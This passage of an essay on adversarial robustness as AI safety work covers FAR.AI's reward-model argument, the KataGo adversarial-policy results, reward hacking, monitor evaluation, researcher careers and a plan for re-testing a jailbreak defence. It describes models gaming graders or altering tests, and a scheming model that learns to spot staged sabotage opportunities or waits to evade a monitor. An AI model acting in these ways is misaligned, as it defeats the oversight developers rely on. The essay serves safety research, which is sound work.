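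| Scores answers, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Works with copies of itself to produce better answers, which the main model then imitates | High | Low | Medium |
| Supplies examples for the main model to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Audits the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

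Imitation is safer because the main model isn't rewarded for exceeding the examples, but for the same reason it can't become much better than whoever wrote them. An audit would be safer if its result didn't affect training, but a company that has spent a fortune on a model will not scrap it after one failed audit. It will adjust the training and try again. If a flawed audit passes a bad model 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten bad versions passes is 65%. This is Greenblatt's monitoring formula again, but repeated attempts, which helped the company against a persistent attacker, here make it more likely to accept a bad model.

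FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. It gave a 45% chance that robustness would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It の counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit these systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar. These estimates imply an 80% chance that developers will train the first transformative systems with exploitable helpers.

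The low figure for an early solution reflects a decade of slow progress on image classifiers. FAR.AI thought a later solution was more likely because by then AI could do much of the research, and vulnerable systems would be costing people a lot of money. It also cited cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but the standard that the US government adopted in 2001 has held up. The 35% reflects the possibility that attacks will keep improving as fast as defences. People are vulnerable to manipulation too, and some lose everything they own to cults. All three numbers are personal judgements from March 2023, before companies built the classifiers that now protect their models.

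FAR.AI preferred training methods that tolerate weak helpers, and did not conclude that everyone should work on robustness. For example, a developer could use several dissimilar helpers, as Greenblatt's plan does with monitors. The developer could also return the main model to an earlier version whenever people correct the reward model, so that the main model keeps nothing it learned from the error.

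### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

The board game Go is a good test of whether helpers will become robust as they become more capable, because Go programs have far surpassed the best human players, and they did so by practising against an opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to KataGo's outputs but not its parameters. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. After the team blocked that trick with a simple rule, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was playing at a level well beyond any human's.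 Training it took just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the ring. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped only somewhat. At ten million search steps a move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. A strong human player on the team learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

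KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions. In one test, the original adversary then lost all 50 games against the new version. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as its original training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind modern language models, in case the original design was causing the weakness. New adversaries defeated all of these defences.

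| Program | New adversary's win rate | Program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo with more such positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the final adversary from those rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Program built on a transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

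Search makes a program harder to beat, so the rates are not directly comparable. The 81% falls to 4% when the program searches 4,096 steps. The 91% came from an entirely new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others were mostly new versions of the ring. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not reliably apply what it learned about one to the next.

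*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a transformer-based network resisted the ring attack better than a comparison network did, over 720 games each. However, the transformer-based network faced only the existing adversary, which KataGo had also learned to beat.

These experiments show that an AI can play far above human level without being robust, even in a game with fixed rules and a limited choice of moves. They also show that training against one attack may fail to stop a similar one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates don't carry over to language models. The defences also made attacks require more resources, and training against a much larger set of attacks might have worked. KataGo tries to win but misreads the board, so it is a model of the helper in FAR.AI's argument rather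 than of a misaligned system.

### When mistakes are cheap to correct

Greenblatt doubts that RLHF needs a robust reward model. If training finds an answer that the reward model overrates, he argues, that answer will appear among the answers people rate next. They will rate it badly, the developer will retrain the reward model, and the answer will stop earning a high reward. The reward model therefore only has to be roughly right about the answers the main model is currently giving, not about every possible text. Weak robustness then means people have to supply more ratings, and Greenblatt expects more capable models to need fewer. He also points to direct preference optimization, a method from 2023 that trains the main model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit.

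Shlegeris agrees with him. Greenblatt and Shlegeris distinguish between low stakes, where no single error does much damage and people can correct errors before they add up, and high stakes, where one error may be irreversible. A chatbot that learns to flatter its users is a low-stakes problem. The stakes are high when an AI agent could destroy a hospital's records, because giving the agent a bad rating afterwards would do little good. Both researchers think robustness is valuable when the stakes are high, which is why Redwood tried to rule out even one failure.

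Adam Gleave, who co-wrote FAR.AI's essay, replied that much depends on how many corrections are needed. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 exploitable errors. People must make 1,000 corrections if each fixes only one error, but about ten are enough if each also fixes half of the remaining errors. The Go results suggest that corrections can generalize poorly, which supports Gleave's point.

But the same results also support Greenblatt. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at a modest search setting, but it stayed vulnerable to adversaries it had not played. That vulnerability may not matter in RLHF, because the company releases the main model and not the reward model. An error in the reward model has done no harm if the main model never found it. For a chatbot whose answers people keep rating during training, this seems to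 me to answer most of FAR.AI's argument.

The argument is less convincing when people can't supply enough ratings. Gleave expects this to happen because a model will need far more reinforcement learning to surpass human experts than to imitate them. People also make mistakes when they rate. FAR.AI mentions a system that learned only to appear to grasp an object, because that was enough to fool the people watching. Greenblatt accepts this danger but considers it a different problem, since a more robust reward model would just predict the mistaken ratings more accurately.

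Gleave made concessions too. He thought human ratings and the penalty for drifting from the original model make RLHF fail less severely than some other methods. He also called robustness largely intractable and was more interested in training methods that don't need it.

### Are today's graders any harder to fool?

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way its developer did not want. FAR.AI's explanation depends on graders having exploitable errors, and they still had many in 2025 and 2026. For example, the automatic grader in Anthropic's 2025 competition gave high marks to some padded answers. Those answers came from contestants seeking a prize, but training a model with the same grader would have rewarded the same padding.

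Niloy and Rahaman's first refusal counter, which missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, is an even simpler case. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to score better on this counter, the easiest way would have been to change the punctuation, which would have made the model look much safer without changing how it behaved.

Neither case was a training run, so they don't show how often training finds such errors or how much harm results. In both cases, people who examined the answers spotted the problem, as Greenblatt would expect. This evidence supports FAR.AI's premise that helpers are exploitable better than it supports the conclusion that exploiting them will produce a dangerous model.

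Some reward hacking also has little to do with adversarial examples. If a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model may learn to alter the tests. The grader is an ordinary program that works as written, so the developer needs to protect the test files, which is a matter of computer security. In other cases the ratings are wrong. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) says that a reward model may encourage harmful answers because it never captured people's preferences accurately. He adds that some of what the reward model did capture may be lost in training the main model. Greater robustness would not fix a reward model that had learned the wrong preferences.

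### Removing a bad disposition or only its signs

Gleave worries more about what remains after people correct an error. If training has rewarded bad behaviour for a while, the model may have acquired a lasting tendency towards it. Punishing the behaviour could remove the tendency, or it could teach the model to misbehave only when nobody will notice.

Adversarial training faces the same difficulty. Suppose a model would sabotage its developer's work if it had a safe opportunity. The developer stages 1,000 fake opportunities and penalizes the model whenever it takes one, until it takes none. The model may have lost the disposition to sabotage, or it may have learned to recognize fakes, and either would produce a perfect score. The developer can be fairly confident that the model would take fewer than three in a thousand similar fakes, but if the model can tell fakes from real opportunities,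 the score is almost no evidence of what it would do with a real one.

Redwood saw a mild version of this. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognizing telltale signs of the contractors' attacks and flagging text more readily when they appeared, without getting better at detecting injuries in general. The classifier had no aims to hide; ordinary training produced this result because the signs were easier to learn than the concept of injury. FAR.AI's essay cites a 2017 case in which adversarial training made image classifiers look robust to the usual attacks but left them highly vulnerable to adversarial examples generated using another model.

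Wang and colleagues saw part of what changed inside the Go program KataGo by comparing its network before and after it trained on ring positions. The largest differences were in a few parts of one layer, and the same parts responded when the team broke a ring by changing a single stone. The training had therefore changed how KataGo processed rings and not just its final choice of move. The change was still too narrow, since new versions of the ring still beat it.

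Ziegler's remedy was to run many more rounds. Once the classifier had learned the signs of one batch of attacks, those attacks would stop working, and the contractors would have to write examples that looked more and more like ordinary text. Eventually the classifier could pass only by recognizing injuries. This works only if the contractors can keep producing such examples. Ziegler expected the difficulty to last until transformative AI, because a model that can recognize the attacks may learn to resist only those. A more capable model would presumably be better at spotting a staged opportunity to misbehave, so the method may be least reliable for the models that people worry about most.

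Preventing a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe may be easier in one respect than preventing a model from describing injuries. Disabling a data centre's security takes a long series of skilled steps, and a model can avoid the catastrophe by not taking them, without needing perfect judgement about thousands of ambiguous sentences. Ziegler counted this among the main reasons for optimism about alignment, and Redwood continued to work on adversarial training after the injury project. Shlegeris lists this use of robustness but is unsure how well it would work on a model already scheming against its developers.

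Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations, might avoid the need for convincing fake scenarios. The developer could in principle search for activations that make the model behave as if it had found a real opportunity to misbehave. Tseng and colleagues suggest the technique for Go as a more efficient way to find many different attacks. With a misaligned model, the developer would still have to recognize the bad behaviour, and sabotage by a capable model might look like an accidental error.

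## How do people move from robustness research into AI safety?

People have taken up robustness research as part of AI safety at least as often as they have entered AI safety through it. Catherine Olsson, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks were already interested in AI safety when they took up robustness, and chose it as a practical place to start. Nicholas Carlini and Aleksander Mądry were known for robustness research years before they joined AI developers in jobs whose descriptions included safety.

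### People who came for the safety

Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had settled on safety before he published anything. In The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he says he wanted to write one ordinary machine learning paper first, to show that he could. That paper introduced a small mathematical component, which he thought of during an internship in 2016 and which he says nearly every leading language model now uses. He then worked on safety, including early studies of how hard it is to make image classifiers robust, and later co-wrote the paper on circuit breakers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed robustness as one of four problems ready for research, along with monitoring, alignment and the hazards of deployment. TIME reports that Hendrycks credits his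 graduate research on safety with helping him become an adviser to xAI.

Gleave worked at several trading firms and at Google DeepMind, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, and earned his doctorate at Berkeley, in a group that studies how to make AI serve human aims. He explained his reasons for working on safety in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. He said that programs that beat people at games still failed in surprising ways, and he thought AI researchers cared more about flashy results than about reliability. He also thought so few people worked on safety that a handful more could make a large difference. He was far from certain that the work would matter, because he gave a 20–30% chance that the problem would get solved by default unless people were completely careless, and about a 10% chance that it was so hard that probably nothing would help.

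In his best-known doctoral project, Gleave studied how easily one can train an agent to beat one particular opponent. It was often easy, and the winning agent could look silly while exploiting a flaw in the other (AXRP, 2020). The attack on KataGo applied the same idea to a far stronger opponent. Gleave then ran FAR.AI, which he co-founded.

Olsson spent three years in a neuroscience doctoral programme at New York University and found the work solitary and slow. In 2016 she asked an acquaintance at OpenAI whether it had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a small programming project to do in her afternoons and evenings, then hired her as a software engineer. She tells Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that she expected prestige and good pay from a rising field, and that friends of hers worried about AI's long-term effects. After joining, she was struck by how few people were thinking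 seriously about the long term, and began to steer her career towards it.

By 2018 Olsson was on Google Brain's adversarial machine learning team, led by Ian Goodfellow. She valued studying attacks that change every pixel a little because they showed that networks were not learning the concepts people wanted them to learn, though she did not think anyone would really attack a system that way. She also valued the field because researchers agreed on the questions and the tools. There was, in her phrase, "a crank to turn", so an early doctoral student or a good engineer could contribute without having to invent a research field. According to *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020), by July 2020 she was working on risks from advanced AI at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She later joined Anthropic.

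### People who came from robustness

Carlini's research subject hardly changed when he moved. He finished his doctorate in 2018 and spent seven years at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, where he helped break many of the defences described earlier. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he says he left because DeepMind's leadership had made it steadily harder to get security papers approved, and he thinks research on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default.

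Carlini considered founding a security nonprofit, which several funders were interested in supporting, and briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic, at first for one year, mainly because he could influence leading models there before their release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at supervising it. If the job went badly, he could leave after two months, whereas a nonprofit would have committed him for years. He did not expect AI to match people at everything within two or three years, though he said he was very unsure. In June 2026, Simon Willison shared a report that Carlini was one of three Anthropic staff meeting the Commerce Department about the suspension of Fable 5.

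Mądry, the MIT professor whose min-max formula underlies adversarial training, moved further from the research. He took leave in 2023 to lead Preparedness, a new OpenAI team that assessed whether the company's models could contribute to catastrophes. In 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning but told CNBC that he would still do core safety work, NBC Connecticut reported. He left in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy, then returned in October. In the post announcing his return, quoted in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he wrote that "we’ve since entered a different regime of AI progress". Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he now works with OpenAI's chief scientist on the safety risks of more capable AI. This strategic work probably draws more on his judgement than on his mathematics.

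*My Research Journey Part 1* describes a less famous researcher's rougher path. The writer studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing and started a doctorate on image robustness there in 2017. Hoping to copy the human visual system, which small pixel changes don't fool, the writer read neuroscience, consulted neuroscientists and tried a series of brain-inspired designs. None withstood strong attacks, and the work produced hardly any papers for more than two years. In 2020 the writer switched to attacking systems with physical objects, and two of the resulting papers were selected for oral presentations at leading conferences. The writer then took a postdoctoral job at Berkeley, working on jailbreaks and prompt injection, where stronger attacks again defeated new defences. The writer now suspects that the whole field is treating symptoms rather than the underlying problem.

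Olsson's research crank seems to have produced results much more easily for attacks than for defences. A successful attack is a result in itself, but a student whose defence is broken has usually lost a year of work, unless other people learn something from the failure.

All six of these cases are success stories, including the last. People get interviews and fellowships because their careers went well, so these cases don't show what share of the students who enter the field end up in jobs like these. Some of the six also had help that others can't count on. Olsson knew OpenAI's co-founder from MIT, and Carlini admits that Anthropic gave him assurances about his research that it might not give to someone else.

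### What carries over

The posts that UK AISI lists under its red team suggest where the skills can lead. Six of the seven from 2025 are about attackers and safeguards, including work on open-weight models and poisoned training data. Of the seven from 2026, up to late November, one is about jailbreaks. The rest are about what models do of their own accord, such as cheating in tests or sabotaging safety research, or about the monitors that watch them. The list may understate the jailbreak work, since the team also tests products for companies, but the same red team can evidently work on both kinds of question.

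Threat modelling transfers to AI safety almost unchanged. Someone who has learned to ask what an attacker knows and how many tries he gets can ask the same about an AI agent under a monitor, including whether the agent sees which of its actions raised an alarm and whether it can send messages to other copies of itself. A developer who hasn't settled these points can't say what a good score for the monitor means.

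The habit of testing adaptively transfers too. UK AISI's post of November 2026 presents a case study in which the choice of attack policy in an evaluation could undermine the claim that a monitor is reliable. A monitor tested only on an AI that sabotages every task will look excellent, because such an AI soon gets caught, but it may still miss an AI that waits for one good opportunity. Robustness researchers made this mistake for years with image classifiers and should recognise it.

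Robustness researchers also know how to write programs that search for the inputs a model handles worst. Developers use such programs to find jailbreaks before criminals do, and the same programs can look for bad answers that a reward model scores highly. The researchers' distrust of their own defences is harder to teach and at least as useful. When an attack's success rate drops to zero, they check the attack for bugs before concluding that the defence works. An alignment researcher who seems to have trained away a bad behaviour should be just as suspicious.

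Academic robustness research gives people little practice at responsible disclosure. A defence for small photographs usually had no users, so a researcher who broke it could simply publish. People from computer security have much more practice at telling a company about a flaw, agreeing on a publication date and deciding which details to leave out. In September 2025 UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far those methods can help with AI safeguards.

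### What they have to learn

Someone who has worked only with image classifiers needs to learn how developers train language models, from the initial training on a huge body of text to the later stages that teach a model to refuse requests. When Daniel Ziegler, who later led Redwood's injury project, wanted a job at OpenAI in 2018, he took a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, read one or two a day with a housemate, and reimplemented a handful until they worked. This took six weeks, with some 12-hour days. The list would be different now, but people who rebuild a result still find gaps in their understanding that they would miss by only reading. Ziegler guessed that about 75% of a machine learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's: writing models, running experiments and fixing bugs.

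Misuse research also requires knowledge of the subject being misused, which FAR.AI's labellers lacked. Most computer scientists can learn some hacking more easily than some virology, and a newcomer who prefers biology will need to work with a biologist.

A company has to consider wrong refusals, delay and computing cost when it adds a defence to a product, but researchers can ignore them when writing a paper. A researcher who has never had to justify them may propose defences that no company will run.

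Robustness researchers who want to work on more than misuse probably have the most to learn about the concepts of alignment. Ziegler divides the problem into giving a system the right objective and getting it to pursue that objective robustly. Robustness research offers practice with the second part but very little with the first, since the labels already define an image classifier's objective. Olsson warns people who want to work on "AI safety" in general that it is "definitely not one field". Some of the groups she mentions were teaching models from human feedback, others were proving theorems about decisions, and they needed very different people. She advises newcomers to decide which problem they think will matter, then find out what skills it takes.

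### Who employs them in late 2026

Developers hire people to attack their models, build safety classifiers and study new defences. Carlini points out that some security staff apply existing research to the product and don't publish. Not all of the people in charge come from robustness research. Willison notes that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, was once a special adviser to the British prime minister, and that the company's head of safeguards used to be an engineering director at Google DeepMind.

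Senior AI safety jobs can pay very well. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was offering about $550,000 for a new head of preparedness, the job Mądry once held. That salary is for an executive responsible for catastrophic risks, so it is a poor guide to what a beginner would earn.

These jobs can also change quickly. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. The next month, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. That autumn the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled (Hindustan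 Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). The details may never become public, but someone used to academic openness should ask before joining what they may discuss with outsiders, and through which channels. Carlini spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from founders to junior researchers, before he accepted.

In government, UK AISI offers the closest match to a robustness researcher's training. Davies says his team's daily work is to attack leading models, look for new kinds of attack, and then work with the developers on fixes. The team was hiring when he gave his talk. A government tester can compare several companies' systems, which an employee of one company normally can't.

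Nonprofits cover a wider range of subjects. FAR.AI red-teams other people's defences and also studies how networks plan and whether "lie detectors" can help catch deceptive models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*. Some nonprofit staff now work inside the companies they assess. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give people from METR, which evaluates advanced models, much the same access as employees, including office space and internal tools. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's staff may not share the designs of its models, and that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could publish. These evaluators therefore have more access than academics but less freedom to write about it.

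Researchers at universities are freer to choose their questions and publish the answers, but companies own the strongest models and their classifiers. Researchers can also work at specialist testing firms such as Gray Swan AI, which partnered with UK AISI on the public competition mentioned earlier. Such competitions let outsiders attack models legally and earn a score that employers can check.

### Fellowships, prizes and grants

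MATS's page *Nicholas Carlini* lists him as a mentor in the Anthropic stream of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones. His topics there are red-teaming, scheming and deception, "control" (keeping a possibly hostile AI from doing damage) and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them). This mix would suit a robustness student who wants to try alignment without giving up familiar methods.

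People can take part in reward programmes without a degree or job offer, but the programmes are a poor source of income. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, participants spent thousands of hours on attacks, but nobody produced a universal jailbreak, which could have earned up to $15,000. Newcomers can still learn about a real defence from a failed attempt, and they may value that more than the money. Anthropic's later HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 also gives people an authorised way to report what they find.

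Larger grants tend to go to people with a track record. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025) announced an early-career award for someone who already ran a research institute. Gleave's website dates the doctorate to 2022, three years before the award. The funders willing to back Carlini's nonprofit were also supporting a well-known researcher.

### A first project: testing someone else's defence

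A newcomer can do useful work by re-evaluating a published defence on a rented graphics processor. Suppose a paper presents a way to train a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters to resist jailbreaks. The paper claims that attackers get answers to only 2% of harmful requests, even with 50 tries at each, and that the training doesn't make the model refuse harmless ones.

The 2% claim is a good one to test because a single experiment can refute it, unlike "our method makes models safer". It also helps to choose a defence whose trained model is available to download. If the newcomer has to rebuild the defence and it fails, nobody will know whether the idea or the copy was at fault.

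A new attack needs to keep all three conditions of the paper's threat model: the attacker may send text, may know how the defence works, and gets 50 tries. If the paper had allowed only one try, giving the attacker 50 would raise the success rate even without a new attack. An attacker who retrains the model would also defeat the defence, but that would not contradict the paper's claims.

The newcomer first reproduces the old result by running the paper's own attacks on the model with and without the defence. If the defended model complies with 15% of requests instead of the reported 2%, the most likely explanation is a difference in settings or in the program that judges the answers, and the newcomer has to find it before going further. The attacks are also run on the undefended model because an attack that fails against it is not a serious test of the defence.

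The newcomer should design an attack that targets what the defence relies on. For instance, if the defence was trained on one-message attacks, they should also test it with longer conversations. They should develop the attack on one set of requests and measure it on another, because otherwise it may only work on a few lucky examples. Both models should get the same attack budget. The requests don't need to involve weapons. Failure on requests for petty fraud is enough to disprove the defence's claim, and the answers are much safer to store.

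The project also needs to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass every other test. About 200 harmless requests are enough to start, half ordinary and half containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program.

Here are some invented results.

| Test | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
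| Harmful requests answered, no jailbreak | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Harmful requests answered, the paper's attacks | 52 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Harmful requests answered, the new attack | 61 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4 of 200 | 22 of 200 |

The 3 in 100 agrees with the paper. The 34 doesn't, and it can't be bad luck, because if the true rate were 2%, even seven or more successes would occur in only about one test in 250. The defence still stopped 27 of the 61 requests that the new attack would otherwise have unlocked, so "broken" would be too strong a word. It also raised wrong refusals from 2% to 11%, which many users would mind more.

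With 100 requests, 50 tries each, 500 tokens per answer and two models, the main test produces 5 million tokens. On a processor that rents for $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second, that takes under an hour and a half and costs less than $3. A white-box search costs much more. If it processes 250,000 candidate prompts of 100 tokens for each request, at 10,000 tokens a second, the two models need about 140 hours and $280. Trying it on 20 requests first would cost about $56. The newcomer's own time will probably be a bigger constraint than money, since checking 200 of the judge's decisions by hand at 90 seconds each takes five hours.

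Newcomers should tell the inventors before publishing, because the inventors may spot a mistake and a draft they have read is more convincing. If there is reason to think the attack also works on a commercial product, the newcomer should report it through the company's reporting programme and not test it on the live service without permission. The paper can describe the weakness and give the measurements without including working prompts.

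A newcomer's write-up should include the failures too, because readers need to know how many attacks the newcomer tried, how long each took and how often the judge was wrong. For an employer, a careful account of a defence that survived may be better evidence of skill than a quick break, because such an account is much harder to make convincing.

### Doctorate, engineering or security

A doctorate suits people who want to choose their own questions and can work for years without much structure. Olsson compares it to a hacker space, a shared workshop that is very useful to people who arrive with a project but not to those who just start plugging things together. She advises against starting one straight after an undergraduate degree, where other people set every task. The length of a doctorate is also a serious drawback in a field that moves this fast. For example, the Tsinghua student started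 on image classifiers in 2017, and by the end of 2022 many researchers in related fields had turned to language models.

The engineering route can be much quicker. Ziegler went on leave from his doctorate at Stanford after two weeks, partly because he had no research vision of his own, and found that he could join a team that already had one. He prepared for six weeks, but he already had a computer science degree from MIT, research experience and a place at Stanford. This was also in 2018, when OpenAI's safety team had six people and was advertising for a software engineer, with no machine learning experience required. In *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Olsson likewise wrote that some safety teams were looking for more engineers. Those openings may no longer exist on the same terms, but applying takes little effort.

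People who test software security for a living can take a route that neither Ziegler nor Olsson took. They know how to think like an intruder, write a report that a company can act on, and keep a flaw confidential until it is fixed. They are also familiar with much of what surrounds a commercial model, including its logs and account bans. They usually lack machine learning knowledge, so they are better placed to work on jailbreaks and monitoring than on reward models. Some large technology companies have teams that attack machine learning products, and a security engineer at such a company may be able to join one without changing employers or going back to university.

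## Is robustness a good choice for someone who wants to reduce AI risk?

Someone who could get a job in robustness might still do more good in another field. People who choose work by how much good it would do usually ask how large the problem is, how much progress one more person could make, how many others already work on it, and how well the work suits them. The answers for robustness have changed since O'Gara and Greenblatt argued about misuse in 2023.

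### How much is at stake?

Greenblatt doubted that preventing misuse through an API (the interface that lets customers' software use a company's model) was the best focus for many people. He would have remained somewhat sceptical even if he were wrong about how easy the safeguards are to build.

He saw four main routes to serious harm: cybercrime, mass persuasion, bioterrorism and unauthorised AI research during some future pause. He thought cybercrime and persuasion would take so many queries that society would probably notice well before the damage was comparable to ten million deaths, and governments could then restrict access. Developers could catch unauthorised research by checking random samples of their traffic. He wasn't convinced that AI advice would make a bioterrorist attack that killed over 100 million people much more likely, partly because attackers would still need repeated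 physical experiments. He added that many people who know more about the subject disagree and consider some of their reasons too dangerous to publish.

The suspension of Fable 5 three days after its release somewhat supports his view of governments. But officials can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A successful jailbreak is also more useful to an attacker than it was in 2023. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 30–40% of its test performance when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, using as much reasoning as possible, lost 0–25%, depending on the test, and still outscored an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every test.

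Greenblatt prefers other work partly because of how he compares misuse with misaligned AI. O'Gara pointed out that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about a rogue AI suddenly killing everyone. Greenblatt agreed, but thought this difficulty reduces the overall danger from rogue AI less than it reduces the danger from misuse. A human attacker has to ask the right questions, get them past the monitors and solve whatever the AI can't. An escaped AI could supply the skill itself, work for months and be very hard to shut down.

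*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) quotes the more extreme view that malicious users are a distraction because nobody knows how to control an AI with human-level general ability, so everyone will die no matter who builds it. This argument only makes sense for someone who is almost certain of that outcome. Someone who gives it a 20% chance still has to plan for the other 80%, in which misuse could do great damage.

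O'Gara replied to Greenblatt that he had never claimed robustness was the best choice for any particular person. He wanted it to count as useful safety research and to appear in safety courses, but thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on safety. He expected the field to grow to 10,000 people later in the decade, and worried that popular topics, such as working out what happens inside models, could not absorb them all. His limit would then allow 500 to 1,000 people to work on robustness. Greenblatt agreed with basically all of O'Gara's reply.

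Their agreement is less useful to an individual choosing a career than it seems, because a field can need several hundred robustness researchers and already have that many, or have enough of one kind and very few of another.

### Ten thousand papers

By Gleave's count in 2024, researchers had written about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to prevent misuse, since a disaster involving their model could ruin them. A newcomer might reasonably conclude that plenty of people are working on the problem.

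The commercial motive matters because it means a company will usually fill a job even if a particular candidate doesn't apply. Suppose it hires the best applicant for its red team, and she finds 12 serious weaknesses a year. If the runner-up would have found 10, the company gains only two discoveries a year by hiring the best applicant. Her effect on its safeguards is therefore much smaller than her list of achievements suggests, though the runner-up can do other useful work.

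However, in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that the many conference papers on attacking language models, taken together, do not address the right problems. Much of this research is about finding a single message that makes a model break its rules. Wang and colleagues want more research on whole conversations, on attackers who get only a few tries before a ban, on recognising one person behind many accounts, and on fixing new vulnerabilities quickly. They also want researchers to attack the monitors and to test each safeguard separately, because two safeguards that miss the same attacks may be no better than one.

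The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells testing, so they have some interest in giving it a larger role. But their list closely matches what Greenblatt's plan needed, and most of the items on it have little to do with the 10,000 papers. Companies' incentives also produce uneven results. In its tests, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for two competing models. No company has much reason to pay for a fair public comparison.

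In his 2025 essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando compares jailbreak research to the contests for the best score on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. He advises researchers not to write new jailbreak papers unless they have a very good reason. One objection he collected is that people judge the impact of their own work badly and tend to think theirs is worth writing, so reviewers should help decide.

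Rando and his co-authors on the earlier position paper accept two reasons for research in this field. One is to expose a real security weakness, even if nobody can define the harm precisely. The other is to improve scientific understanding, for which they recommend narrow, formal problems. They want every paper to state which of these is its purpose.

This distinction helps reconcile some seemingly conflicting advice. Wang, Knight and colleagues want realistic tests of complete products. Leo Schwinn and colleagues, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, want academics to study simpler problems on open models, with a separate test for each kind of harm. They fear that the field will otherwise be "treading water", as they think it was with images. A student without access to a company's logs can follow Schwinn's advice much more easily.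 Someone on a company's safeguards team is better placed to work on Scale AI's list, and may waste that access by working on a public benchmark.

So only parts of the field are neglected, and those parts are often harder to enter because they require product data, knowledge of a dangerous subject, or patience with problems that don't produce a quick paper.

### Are language models easier to defend than image classifiers?

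Progress on making image classifiers robust has been discouraging. Wang, Knight and colleagues note that even on CIFAR-10, after more than a decade of work, classifiers with the leading defences are still much less accurate under attack than on ordinary images.

Dan Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, replied more hopefully to Shlegeris's remarks on the uses of robustness. He agreed that progress on images had been extraordinarily slow, but had come to think robustness was "much more tractable" for language models. He mentioned a forthcoming paper, probably the one he co-wrote on circuit breakers. If so, his evidence did not hold up well, since people soon got past that defence with attacks spread over whole conversations.

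Later results support his view better, because the classifiers that companies introduced in 2025 and 2026 greatly increased the time an expert needs to break the best-defended systems.

In early 2025 Rando and colleagues warned against reading too much into signs of progress. They thought newer models were probably harder to attack on average but barely more resistant to the worst attacks. They also worried that outsiders can't properly test layered, secret defences, and that another decade of work might achieve little.

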